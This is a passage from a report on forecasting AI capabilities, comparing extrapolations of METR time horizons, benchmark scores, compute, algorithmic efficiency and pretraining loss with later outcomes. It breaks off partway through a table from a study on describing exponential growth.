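The formula treats the latest value as exact, so for AI measurements the band also has to include the variance of that measurement. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5, for example, ran from 170 to 729 minutes, a standard deviation of about half a doubling. When measurements are this noisy, it can also be safer to start from the fitted line, or from somewhere between the line and the latest value, than to treat a single high reading as real progress.

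### Extrapolations that can now be checked

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) forecasts scores on three benchmarks from little more than release dates. The method starts with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two models' answers. A straight line predicts the top rating on a future date, and an S-shaped curve converts that rating into a benchmark score.

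They first tested six methods on 38 existing models, withholding the later results from each method. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points when they used dates to predict ratings and then ratings to predict scores, and 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from dates. Replacing the ratings with a summary of several benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2, but too few leading models had all the scores needed for the summary.

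The forecasts were for January 2026, so the best scores at the end of 2025 are a fair comparison. The AI Digest respondents forecast the same benchmarks at about the same time.

| Benchmark | Extrapolation | AI Digest median | Best score, end of 2025 | Signed error of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −6.1 |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% | +16 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.40 |

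On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the mechanical method was slightly more accurate than 421 people, but like them it forecast too high on one benchmark and too low on the other.

The method did far worse on RE-Bench. For the other two benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues could fit the best published results, which came from teams that had tuned their tools and prompts. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results for eight models, and they described forecasts from untuned models as conservative. They also warned that the method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem. The RE-Bench forecast was for a model's score with ordinary effort, but it was compared with the best score anyone achieved.

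Extrapolation can overshoot too, especially when the forecaster assumes growth will accelerate. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the record was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% that August, which gives a pace ratio of 0.45 in log-odds. Another reader noted that the scenario's accelerating curve put the 80% time horizon at 4 hours by the end of 2025. METR's record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, so the curve was at least 1.4 doublings too high.

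In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls having seen similar, reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, mainly because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Such fast progress could have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

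### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The record was Opus 4.5's, at about 5 hours, and there were 11.5 months to go. If the horizon doubled every seven months, as it had since 2019, it would reach

5 × 2^(11.5/7) ≈ 16 hours

With a doubling time of four months, closer to the recent pace, the trend gives about 37 hours. The geometric midpoint of 16 and 37 is about 24, which was Cotra's median. Her own account in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is less tidy than this reconstruction. She took the long-run trend's answer, somewhat under 20 hours, and raised it to 24 because growth might have sped up.

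The geometric midpoint gives both growth rates equal weight. It is also exactly what a forecaster would get by assuming the fast trend lasts for half the period and the slow trend for the other half.

Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Adding up the variances from the previous pages, in squared doublings, gives a rough check on the width of that range. If *K* is again 0.5 a year, future shocks contribute 0.24. The measurement error on Opus 4.5 contributes 0.29, and not knowing which of the two slopes is right contributes 0.38. The total is 0.91, which puts the 20th and 80th percentiles at 14 and 42 hours. Given that assumed *K*, her range was about as wide as it should have been.

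#### Twelve hours in February

METR published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20 and corrected a mistake in its analysis two weeks later. The corrected estimate was about 12 hours, which was already half of Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year, with ten months left. She concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

The Opus 4.6 measurement alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By then, the slow trend implied a horizon of 6.4 hours and the fast one 7.7 hours. METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included both.

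The estimate also depended heavily on a few tasks. When METR left out the tasks that it had made public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, which lies between the two trends. The same change generally moved other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on the public RE-Bench tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. After the release of Opus 4.5, *How to game the METR plot* had argued that success on a few long RE-Bench tasks could raise a model's horizon considerably.

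Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She gave more weight to the raw results. METR had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, and such projects take people weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours, if it was still possible to measure by then. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 by the end of the year requires a doubling about every 3.3 months.

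#### The measurements since then

METR's tests can no longer show whether either forecast was right. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its measurement page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, none of which would take a person more than 30 hours. In August, the page still had no measurements for several newer models, including GPT-5.5. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

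The 80% horizon gives a rough estimate for May. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 10 times for Opus 4.6. Ratios in that range would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon between 17 and 32 hours. Cotra's median of 24 hours is near the middle of that range, so models may have reached it more than seven months early.

A later estimate supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR horizons. He estimated the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1, and its 50% horizon would be longer. Cotra's January forecast was therefore very probably too low, but estimates of how much too low rely on conversions, not on METR's measurements.

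### Has the trend become steeper?

Two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends strongly on the start date of the data used to fit the trend.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | 5 hours in January becomes, by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
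| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 17 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 32 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 77 hours |

The new suite lacks results for the oldest models, so METR used those models' old estimates for the 2019 row. The 109-day doubling time on the old tasks amounts to tenfold growth a year, which some forecasters now treat as the current trend. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024. This is useful support for a speedup because the index doesn't depend on how long METR's tasks take people, though it covers many of the same models.

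One objection is that the recent trend is based on very few models, so adding or leaving out one strong model changes the estimated doubling time. Only 11 of the models that METR re-estimated set a record when they came out. In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 so far, both longer than METR's figures for the period since 2024.

The slope also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, although the old and new estimates covered mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated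 the times for the rest.

#### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Many criticisms of METR's data apply to the horizons and hardly affect the doubling time. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the whole line moves up by one doubling and its slope stays the same. An error tilts the line only if it is larger for recent models than for old ones.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

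Some errors do affect the newest models most. METR probably overestimated many of the longest recorded task times, and only the strongest models complete those tasks. METR found that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by about 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. It called the size of the correction very uncertain.

The effect on the slope is still modest. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Growth from there to 12 hours by February 2026 implies a doubling every 88 days, while growth to 7 hours 38 minutes implies one every 97 days. Both are about half the long-run doubling time, so the speed-up on these tasks looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

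#### Curves that agree about the past

A steeper recent trend could mean that the growth rate rose once or that it keeps rising. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes to the newer data: a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, two curves that can accelerate, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well.

The fitted trends give very different forecasts. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months and reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028. The faster of the accelerating curves reaches it in November 2027, and the levelling curve almost never does. Some forecasters use a horizon of 125 years as a sign that AI could automate programming. The straight line reaches that horizon in July 2032, and the faster accelerating curve reaches it in December 2029.

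Replying to the analysis, a METR researcher suggested that including older models would favour the straight line or something very close to it. The analyst added them and found the four shapes still fit about equally well, though no smooth curve matched a visible kink in the older data.

A forecaster therefore needs a reason from outside the data to choose a shape. AI's growing role in AI research could be one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined whether AI had begun to speed up that research. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Mowshowitz's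 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't fully check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

The same data may contain a jump as well as a change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but this version has both.

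A steeper slope and a one-time jump lead to different forecasts. Suppose progress used to be one unit a year and was two units in the past year. If the slope doubled, progress next year will again be two units. If the extra unit was a one-time jump, progress will return to one unit. If the year combined a jump of 0.37 with a slope of 1.63, progress will be 1.63 units. Treating a jump as a slope would have been a serious mistake on MATH after Minerva.

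#### Whether the line carries over to real work

Naam objects that extrapolated horizons have little to do with what AI does inside companies. At 80% success, the converted benchmark horizons were 33 times too long compared with OpenAI's data on its own research work, and 41 times too long compared with Google's, for the same models. He also gives ratios of 133 and 177, but those compare the best model anywhere with the models that OpenAI and Google were using.

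METR has always warned about part of this gap. Its tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. The people it times are like new hires who don't know the project. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could finish as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam lists this objection among the replies he received.

A constant 33-fold gap is a delay of about five doublings, or nearly three years at the seven-month pace and 20 months at the four-month pace. It doesn't change the slope. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but a forecaster interested in real work should extrapolate that series as it gets longer, and use METR's series only to forecast performance on METR's tasks.

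### Ceilings, S-curves and saturated tests

No quantity grows exponentially forever, so it is tempting to fit an S-curve from the start. The usual one is

*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *L* is the ceiling and *t*₀ is the date when growth reaches half of it. While *h* is far below *L*, the formula is almost the same as *L*e^(−*kt*₀) × e^(*kt*). The ceiling and the midpoint date then appear only as a single product. A high ceiling reached late and a low ceiling reached soon give the same early data, and no fitting method can separate them.

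The growth rate at any moment is *k*(1 − *h*/*L*). For a quantity that starts out doubling every four months, the doubling time is still only about 4.4 months at a tenth of the ceiling, a difference that would be too small to detect in METR's noisy data. It reaches eight months at half the ceiling. This is why METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its horizons. With no slowdown in the data, tiny changes in the measurements would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

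A forecaster should still allow for a ceiling when independent evidence shows where it is. For test scores, log-odds already build in the ceiling. A budget or a supply of chips can also set a limit. If companies sped up progress by raising the share of computing power they use for reinforcement learning from 1% to 10%, they can repeat that tenfold increase only once. Giving such a limit its own date and probability is better than bending the whole curve towards a guessed maximum. The forecast then becomes a mixture, with some chance that the fast trend continues and some chance that growth returns to the older rate.

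Scores on a test can also flatten while the models continue to improve. A model that could do 30-hour tasks and one that could do 100-hour tasks might both solve nearly everything in METR's current suite. The lack of a reliable new record after May 2026 therefore isn't evidence of a slowdown. Better evidence would be slower gains by models from more than one company, on several tests that still have plenty of unsolved problems.

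The time-horizon scale may stop tracking ability for very long tasks. Cotra points out that a team can split up a project that would take one person months, but can't usefully divide one hour of debugging. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably does 80 hours of work might handle projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without an equal increase in ability. Cotra doubts that splitting projects up will work completely, because doing it well is itself a hard task.

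### Tasks that AI can't do yet

None of these methods works when the score is zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and a line can't be fitted to them. A model that fails 50 out of 50 problems might have a true success rate of anything up to about 6%, and the next model could be close to solving some of them or far from it.

Epoch AI argues that this makes extrapolation a poor guide to AI's effects over a decade, though it is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do to some extent. One of its examples is a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of what AI could do. The table left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, which were among the most important abilities by 2025. People extrapolating from 2016 systems would have expected better versions of them.

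Epoch AI suggests starting from how much computation the human brain needs. Companies can already match the estimated computing power of a brain, and the total it uses over 30 years of learning, but they lack an equally good learning method. Epoch AI estimates that finding one would take at most 10^45 operations, based on what evolution could have used, and thinks people have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30. If that total grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. Spreading the probability evenly over them gives about a 20% chance of finding the method by then. Epoch AI halves this to 10% to account for doubts about the model, but then treats 10% as too low.

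This method avoids anchoring on what AI can do now, but its answer comes almost entirely from the assumed upper limit and the even spread, and we can't test either against past data. The method is a reason not to put the chance near zero, though it is a poor basis for choosing between 10% and 40%.

Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring hard and easier tasks on a single scale. GPT-4 had a 3.5-minute horizon in March 2023, so a benchmark made only of eight-hour tasks would have given no trend to extend. On METR's scale, doubling every seven months from 3.5 minutes gives nearly two hours by February 2026. This forecast would have been 2.7 doublings below the 12 hours measured for Opus 4.6, but it would have predicted a more than 30-fold increase in the horizon.

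A forecaster can quickly test any extrapolated forecast by refitting the line twice, once without the newest model and once with a history that starts a year earlier. If either result falls outside the forecaster's uncertainty band, the band is too narrow. If only the newest model supports a steeper slope, the forecaster can treat it as a possible jump, raising the starting value but keeping the slope unchanged until results from another model confirm the change.

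## Forecasting from compute, spending and algorithmic progress

Instead of extending a line through past results, a forecaster can start from what companies put into their models. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The size of the largest training run depends on how much a company will spend and how many operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms then let researchers reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Effective compute* combines all of these:

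growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

This method can give a date for an ability that no model has yet shown, which extrapolating test scores can't do. But an error in any factor carries into the product and compounds every year.

### How modest errors compound

Suppose a forecaster gets the direction of all three factors right and each yearly rate somewhat too low.

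| Factor | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year | Gap after one year | Gap after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2× | 2.5× | 1.25× | 2.4× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.5× | 2× | 1.33× | 3.2× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 1.5× | 1.15× | 1.8× |
| Effective compute | 3.9× | 7.5× | 1.9× | 14× |

After four years, effective compute has grown 3,164-fold, while the forecaster expected it to grow 231-fold. The pace ratio, measured in logarithms, is still only 1.5. At the forecast rate, effective compute would have taken just under six years to reach its actual level, so the 14-fold error in the quantity corresponds to an error of about two years in the date.

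The example assumes that all three errors are in the same direction. If they were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the typical gap after four years would be about fivefold. Real errors probably aren't independent, because the same investment pays for chips and for the researchers who improve the algorithms. Some algorithms also give larger efficiency gains at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A forecaster who underestimates spending is therefore likely to underestimate efficiency too.

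### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*. It estimates when someone could afford to train transformative AI, which Cotra defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster.

Cotra first estimated how many FLOP the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody knew, so she used several comparisons with biology. Some started from the computing power of the human brain and made different assumptions about how far ahead the model would have to learn to plan. The most demanding comparison was with the total computation of every animal brain over the course of evolution, about 10^45 FLOP. She weighted each comparison and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

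Cotra then forecast how quickly better algorithms would reduce this requirement, how quickly computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. She combined these forecasts to estimate the probability that the necessary training run would be affordable by each year. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) lists the results as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2050, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

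#### Which inputs were wrong

Enough data now exists to check the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, uses John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 with Cotra's assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update.

| Input | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year | Share of the error (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8× | 3.6× | about a quarter |
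| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | about three-quarters |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | all |

Cotra and Davidson were close on both spending and FLOP per dollar, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They slightly underestimated physical compute because they left out the length of training runs, which companies extended. Their forecast of algorithmic efficiency was far too low, with a pace ratio of 4.2.

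A simplified calculation shows how much each error moved the date. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, and Astral Codex Ten puts the distance from there to Cotra's target at about twelve powers of ten. Dividing that distance by a constant growth rate gives these dates:

| Growth rates used | Growth in effective compute per year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 2038 |
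| Efficiency corrected | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042 because growth in her model slows as spending and hardware approach their limits. But the calculation agrees with Astral Codex Ten's judgement that correcting efficiency alone would have removed most of the error. The published rerun used Davidson's model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development. Replacing the inputs with Epoch AI's figures moved that model's median from 2043 to 2030.

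Astral Codex Ten counts the 2030 date in the model's favour because it matches what people in the field now expect. That is weak support, since those people could be wrong too. Only the model's inputs can be scored so far, because transformative AI hasn't arrived.

#### Why efficiency came out so low

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

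Cotra thought this rate was probably too fast for transformative AI, because AlexNet's benchmark was narrow and researchers could work on it directly, whereas a transformative model might need progress on several problems at once. She therefore lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold. This trend damping accounts for about 30% of the error in her efficiency forecast. The other 70% comes from the evidence itself, because continuing the AlexNet trend unchanged would still have given 1.7-fold, compared with the 3.0-fold that Epoch AI measured.

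According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency can improve ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, while companies training the largest models were working on hard ones.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this and warned that such a complicated forecast could depend on one or two rough guesses. Much of the public argument was instead about the biological comparisons. In the simplified calculation, a tenfold change in the training requirement moves the forecast date by 1.8 years, while the error in efficiency moves it by about nine years.

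Marius Hobbhahn, another early critic, objected that Cotra's model used single values rather than distributions for efficiency and the price of computing. With a range of 1.3-fold to 3-fold for efficiency, the simplified calculation gives dates from 2033 to 2042, even without accounting for uncertainty about the target. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% probability to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

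### Growth that was forecast too high, then too low

Compute forecasts have also been far too high. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing 11.5-fold a year. The later measurement was 3.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 6.5 months. Over the five years from 2020, the 2018 trend implies 205,000-fold growth, while the measured rate gives about 600-fold. Extrapolating the 2018 trend would have overestimated growth by a factor of about 340, with a pace ratio of 0.5.

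The trend couldn't last because training runs would have become too expensive. In the written reasons Hadshar collects, XPT participants calculated that the largest run of 2021 would have had to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to stay on trend, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. By 2023 or 2024, a run on trend would have cost $200 billion, more than any company's total budget. Companies in 2012 could make their training runs many times larger at little expense, but each further tenfold increase cost ten times as much unless chips got cheaper. A forecaster in 2018 could have found this limit by converting the trend into dollars.

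The XPT forecasters then made the opposite mistake: they underestimated the cost of the largest training run in 2024 and expected it to grow slowly afterwards. They had seen spending fall far below the old trend, and one team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected a shortage of text to hold back larger models, or pointed to cost-cutting at Google and Meta.

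| Input or result | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending per year | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |
| Growth in efficiency per year | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× | 1.6× to 4.5× |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The dates come from putting each group's inputs into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the training requirement from how models improve with scale. Hadshar found that spending growth caused the largest part of the difference, closely followed by efficiency. Superforecasters' inputs had a similar effect in Cotra's model, where they lowered the chance of affording the training run by 2050 from 46% to about 20%.

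Spending growth of 11% a year doesn't fit what has happened since. For physical compute to grow 3.6-fold a year at that rate of spending growth, cheaper chips and longer training runs would together have had to supply 3.2-fold growth a year, much faster than computing has ever become cheaper. But the XPT rates are averages for 2024 to 2050, and growth in Epoch AI's range can't last that long. Starting from $60 million in 2024, growth of 91% a year would bring the cost of a training run to about $1.3 quadrillion by 2050, more than ten times what the world now produces in a year. The forecasters were right to expect a slowdown at some point, but they seem to have thought it had already begun.

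The efficiency forecasts are harder to judge. The measured 3.0-fold growth is well above both XPT ranges but within Epoch AI's, including a second, higher range that Hadshar gives of 2.2-fold to 5.6-fold. However, the XPT question was about the computation needed to match AlexNet, the same quantity that had misled Cotra. One team doubted that the 44-fold gain would continue because "such levels usually revert to the mean". Another noticed that nobody was submitting new results to OpenAI's efficiency leaderboard. The XPT forecasts may turn out to be accurate for AlexNet, in which case the mistake would be applying them to large language models.

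### A price that falls thirteenfold a year

Epoch AI has since measured a different kind of efficiency, the price of reaching a given score with a finished model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

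The rate depends even more on how long ago a model first reached the score. The price falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. In their most striking example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question with o3 in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a fall of at least 80-fold a year, so anyone extrapolating from this example would be using about the fastest rate in the data.

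If the computation needed for training follows a similar pattern, that would help explain Cotra's error. Hernandez and Brown tracked the computation needed to reach a single level of performance over seven years, and most of those years would have fallen in the slow phase. A company at the frontier keeps moving to new levels of performance, where the gains are fastest.

Replacing Cotra's 1.3 with 13 would be a mistake, though, because her figure is for the computation needed to train a model, while Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay to run one. Their price also includes the effect of cheaper chips, which Cotra's model counts separately. By their comparison, that price fell six times as fast as the price of computing, which on a logarithmic scale means hardware contributed about 1.5-fold a year. The remaining 8-fold or 9-fold combines the effects of better algorithms, smaller models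 and changes in profit margins. Using 13 in the simplified calculation would bring the date forward from 2033 to late 2027, but most of that change would come from using the wrong quantity.

One reader of the article asked how much of the fall is due to investors subsidising customers by covering AI companies' losses. Another argued that the cost of finished work, including failed attempts, checking and human approval, is probably falling much more slowly. Both points are good reasons not to treat the 13-fold figure as a forecast of how fast AI will become affordable for a business.

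### The break in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a direct measure of progress in the first and largest stage of training. During *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, they take the probability the model gave to each correct token and average the negative logarithms:

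pretraining loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct next token)

The figures in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) are for OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

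In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is so large partly because the earlier rate was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from around September 2026, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.06 a year since GPT-3.5. The 2026 rate is about two and a half times that average, which is still a large increase.

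The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up by applying two years of accumulated research and unused computing power within a few months. If so, most of the change was a one-time jump, and the rate should fall once the backlog is gone. The long flat stretch before 2026 fits this explanation well, but that doesn't rule out a lasting speed-up. METR's assessment of Anthropic is separate evidence that AI has begun to accelerate research.

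There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of test data, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the company hadn't corrected for a change in how newer models divide text into tokens. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. The published chart plots them against dates, so it can't show whether the 2026 models improved because OpenAI spent more or because it used compute more efficiently. A forecaster who relies on this chart to multiply a higher efficiency rate by a higher spending rate may be counting one improvement twice.

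These uncertainties affect forecasts of when new abilities will appear. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate, but would take more than two and a half years at the earlier rate.

### From compute to capability

A forecaster can predict compute exactly and still be wrong about what models will do, because models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning after pretraining. A forecaster who knew only o3's pretraining loss would have expected it to be no better than GPT-4o.

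Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but saying that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Loss can also change sharply without a matching change in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on trend when OpenAI's loss did not. To explain the gap, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

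Companies also adopt new methods at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares OpenAI and Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a forecaster who treats the two speedups as successive accelerations of the whole field will overestimate progress over the next few years.

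Extra computation also doesn't improve every ability equally. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models and found one in three of its four measures. The fourth was based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Scores on it kept rising along a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't directed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task. A forecast that assumed growth in compute would speed up progress equally on every benchmark would have been too high for this one.

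Compute is even less closely tied to economic change. With the XPT superforecasters' own inputs, the Direct Approach model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. The question they answered was about a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and they evidently doubted that enough computing power would cause such growth. Correcting their forecasts of spending and efficiency would do little to change this doubt.

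Forecasts that never mention compute also make assumptions about it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats both METR's time horizon and OpenAI's spending on research and training compute as growing at constant rates. While both grow this way, the data can't show how much the time horizon depends on spending. Extending the time-horizon trend to 2030 therefore assumes either that spending will keep growing or that the trend doesn't depend on it.

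A reader can check a forecast built from several growth rates by replacing each rate in turn with the latest measurement and recalculating the date. The rate that changes the date most needs the most scrutiny, including whether researchers measured it on current models and whether it applies to training or running a model. The reader can then change all the rates in the same direction by a plausible amount, converting the spending rate into dollars to check that somebody could pay. If the resulting date falls outside the forecaster's range, the range is too narrow. A forecast of a particular ability also requires evidence of how that ability has changed with compute in the past.

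## Ways of asking, training and combining forecasters

The organisers of a survey or contest can try to reduce errors before any forecasts come in by rewording the questions, training the forecasters, choosing them more carefully or changing how their answers will be combined. Psychologists call such changes debiasing methods.

The best experiments on these methods test ways of describing growth, mostly using the spread of COVID-19 or a similar disease. They show that people do the arithmetic much better when the question makes it easy. But forecasting AI also requires judging how long a trend will last, and no controlled experiment seems to have shown that any of these methods makes forecasts of AI progress more accurate.

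### Describing growth in doublings

*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) reports a March 2020 experiment with 459 Swiss university students, none of whom was studying science, engineering or mathematics. The students read about an imaginary country with 974 cases of a disease and answered questions without a calculator. Some, chosen at random, read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the others read that cases were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Some had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days, and the rest how long it would take to reach a million. Everyone also answered a version with slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling every eight days.

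| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rate given | Median answer, doubling time given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 1 million | 15,000 (90% underestimated growth) | 256,000 (67%) |
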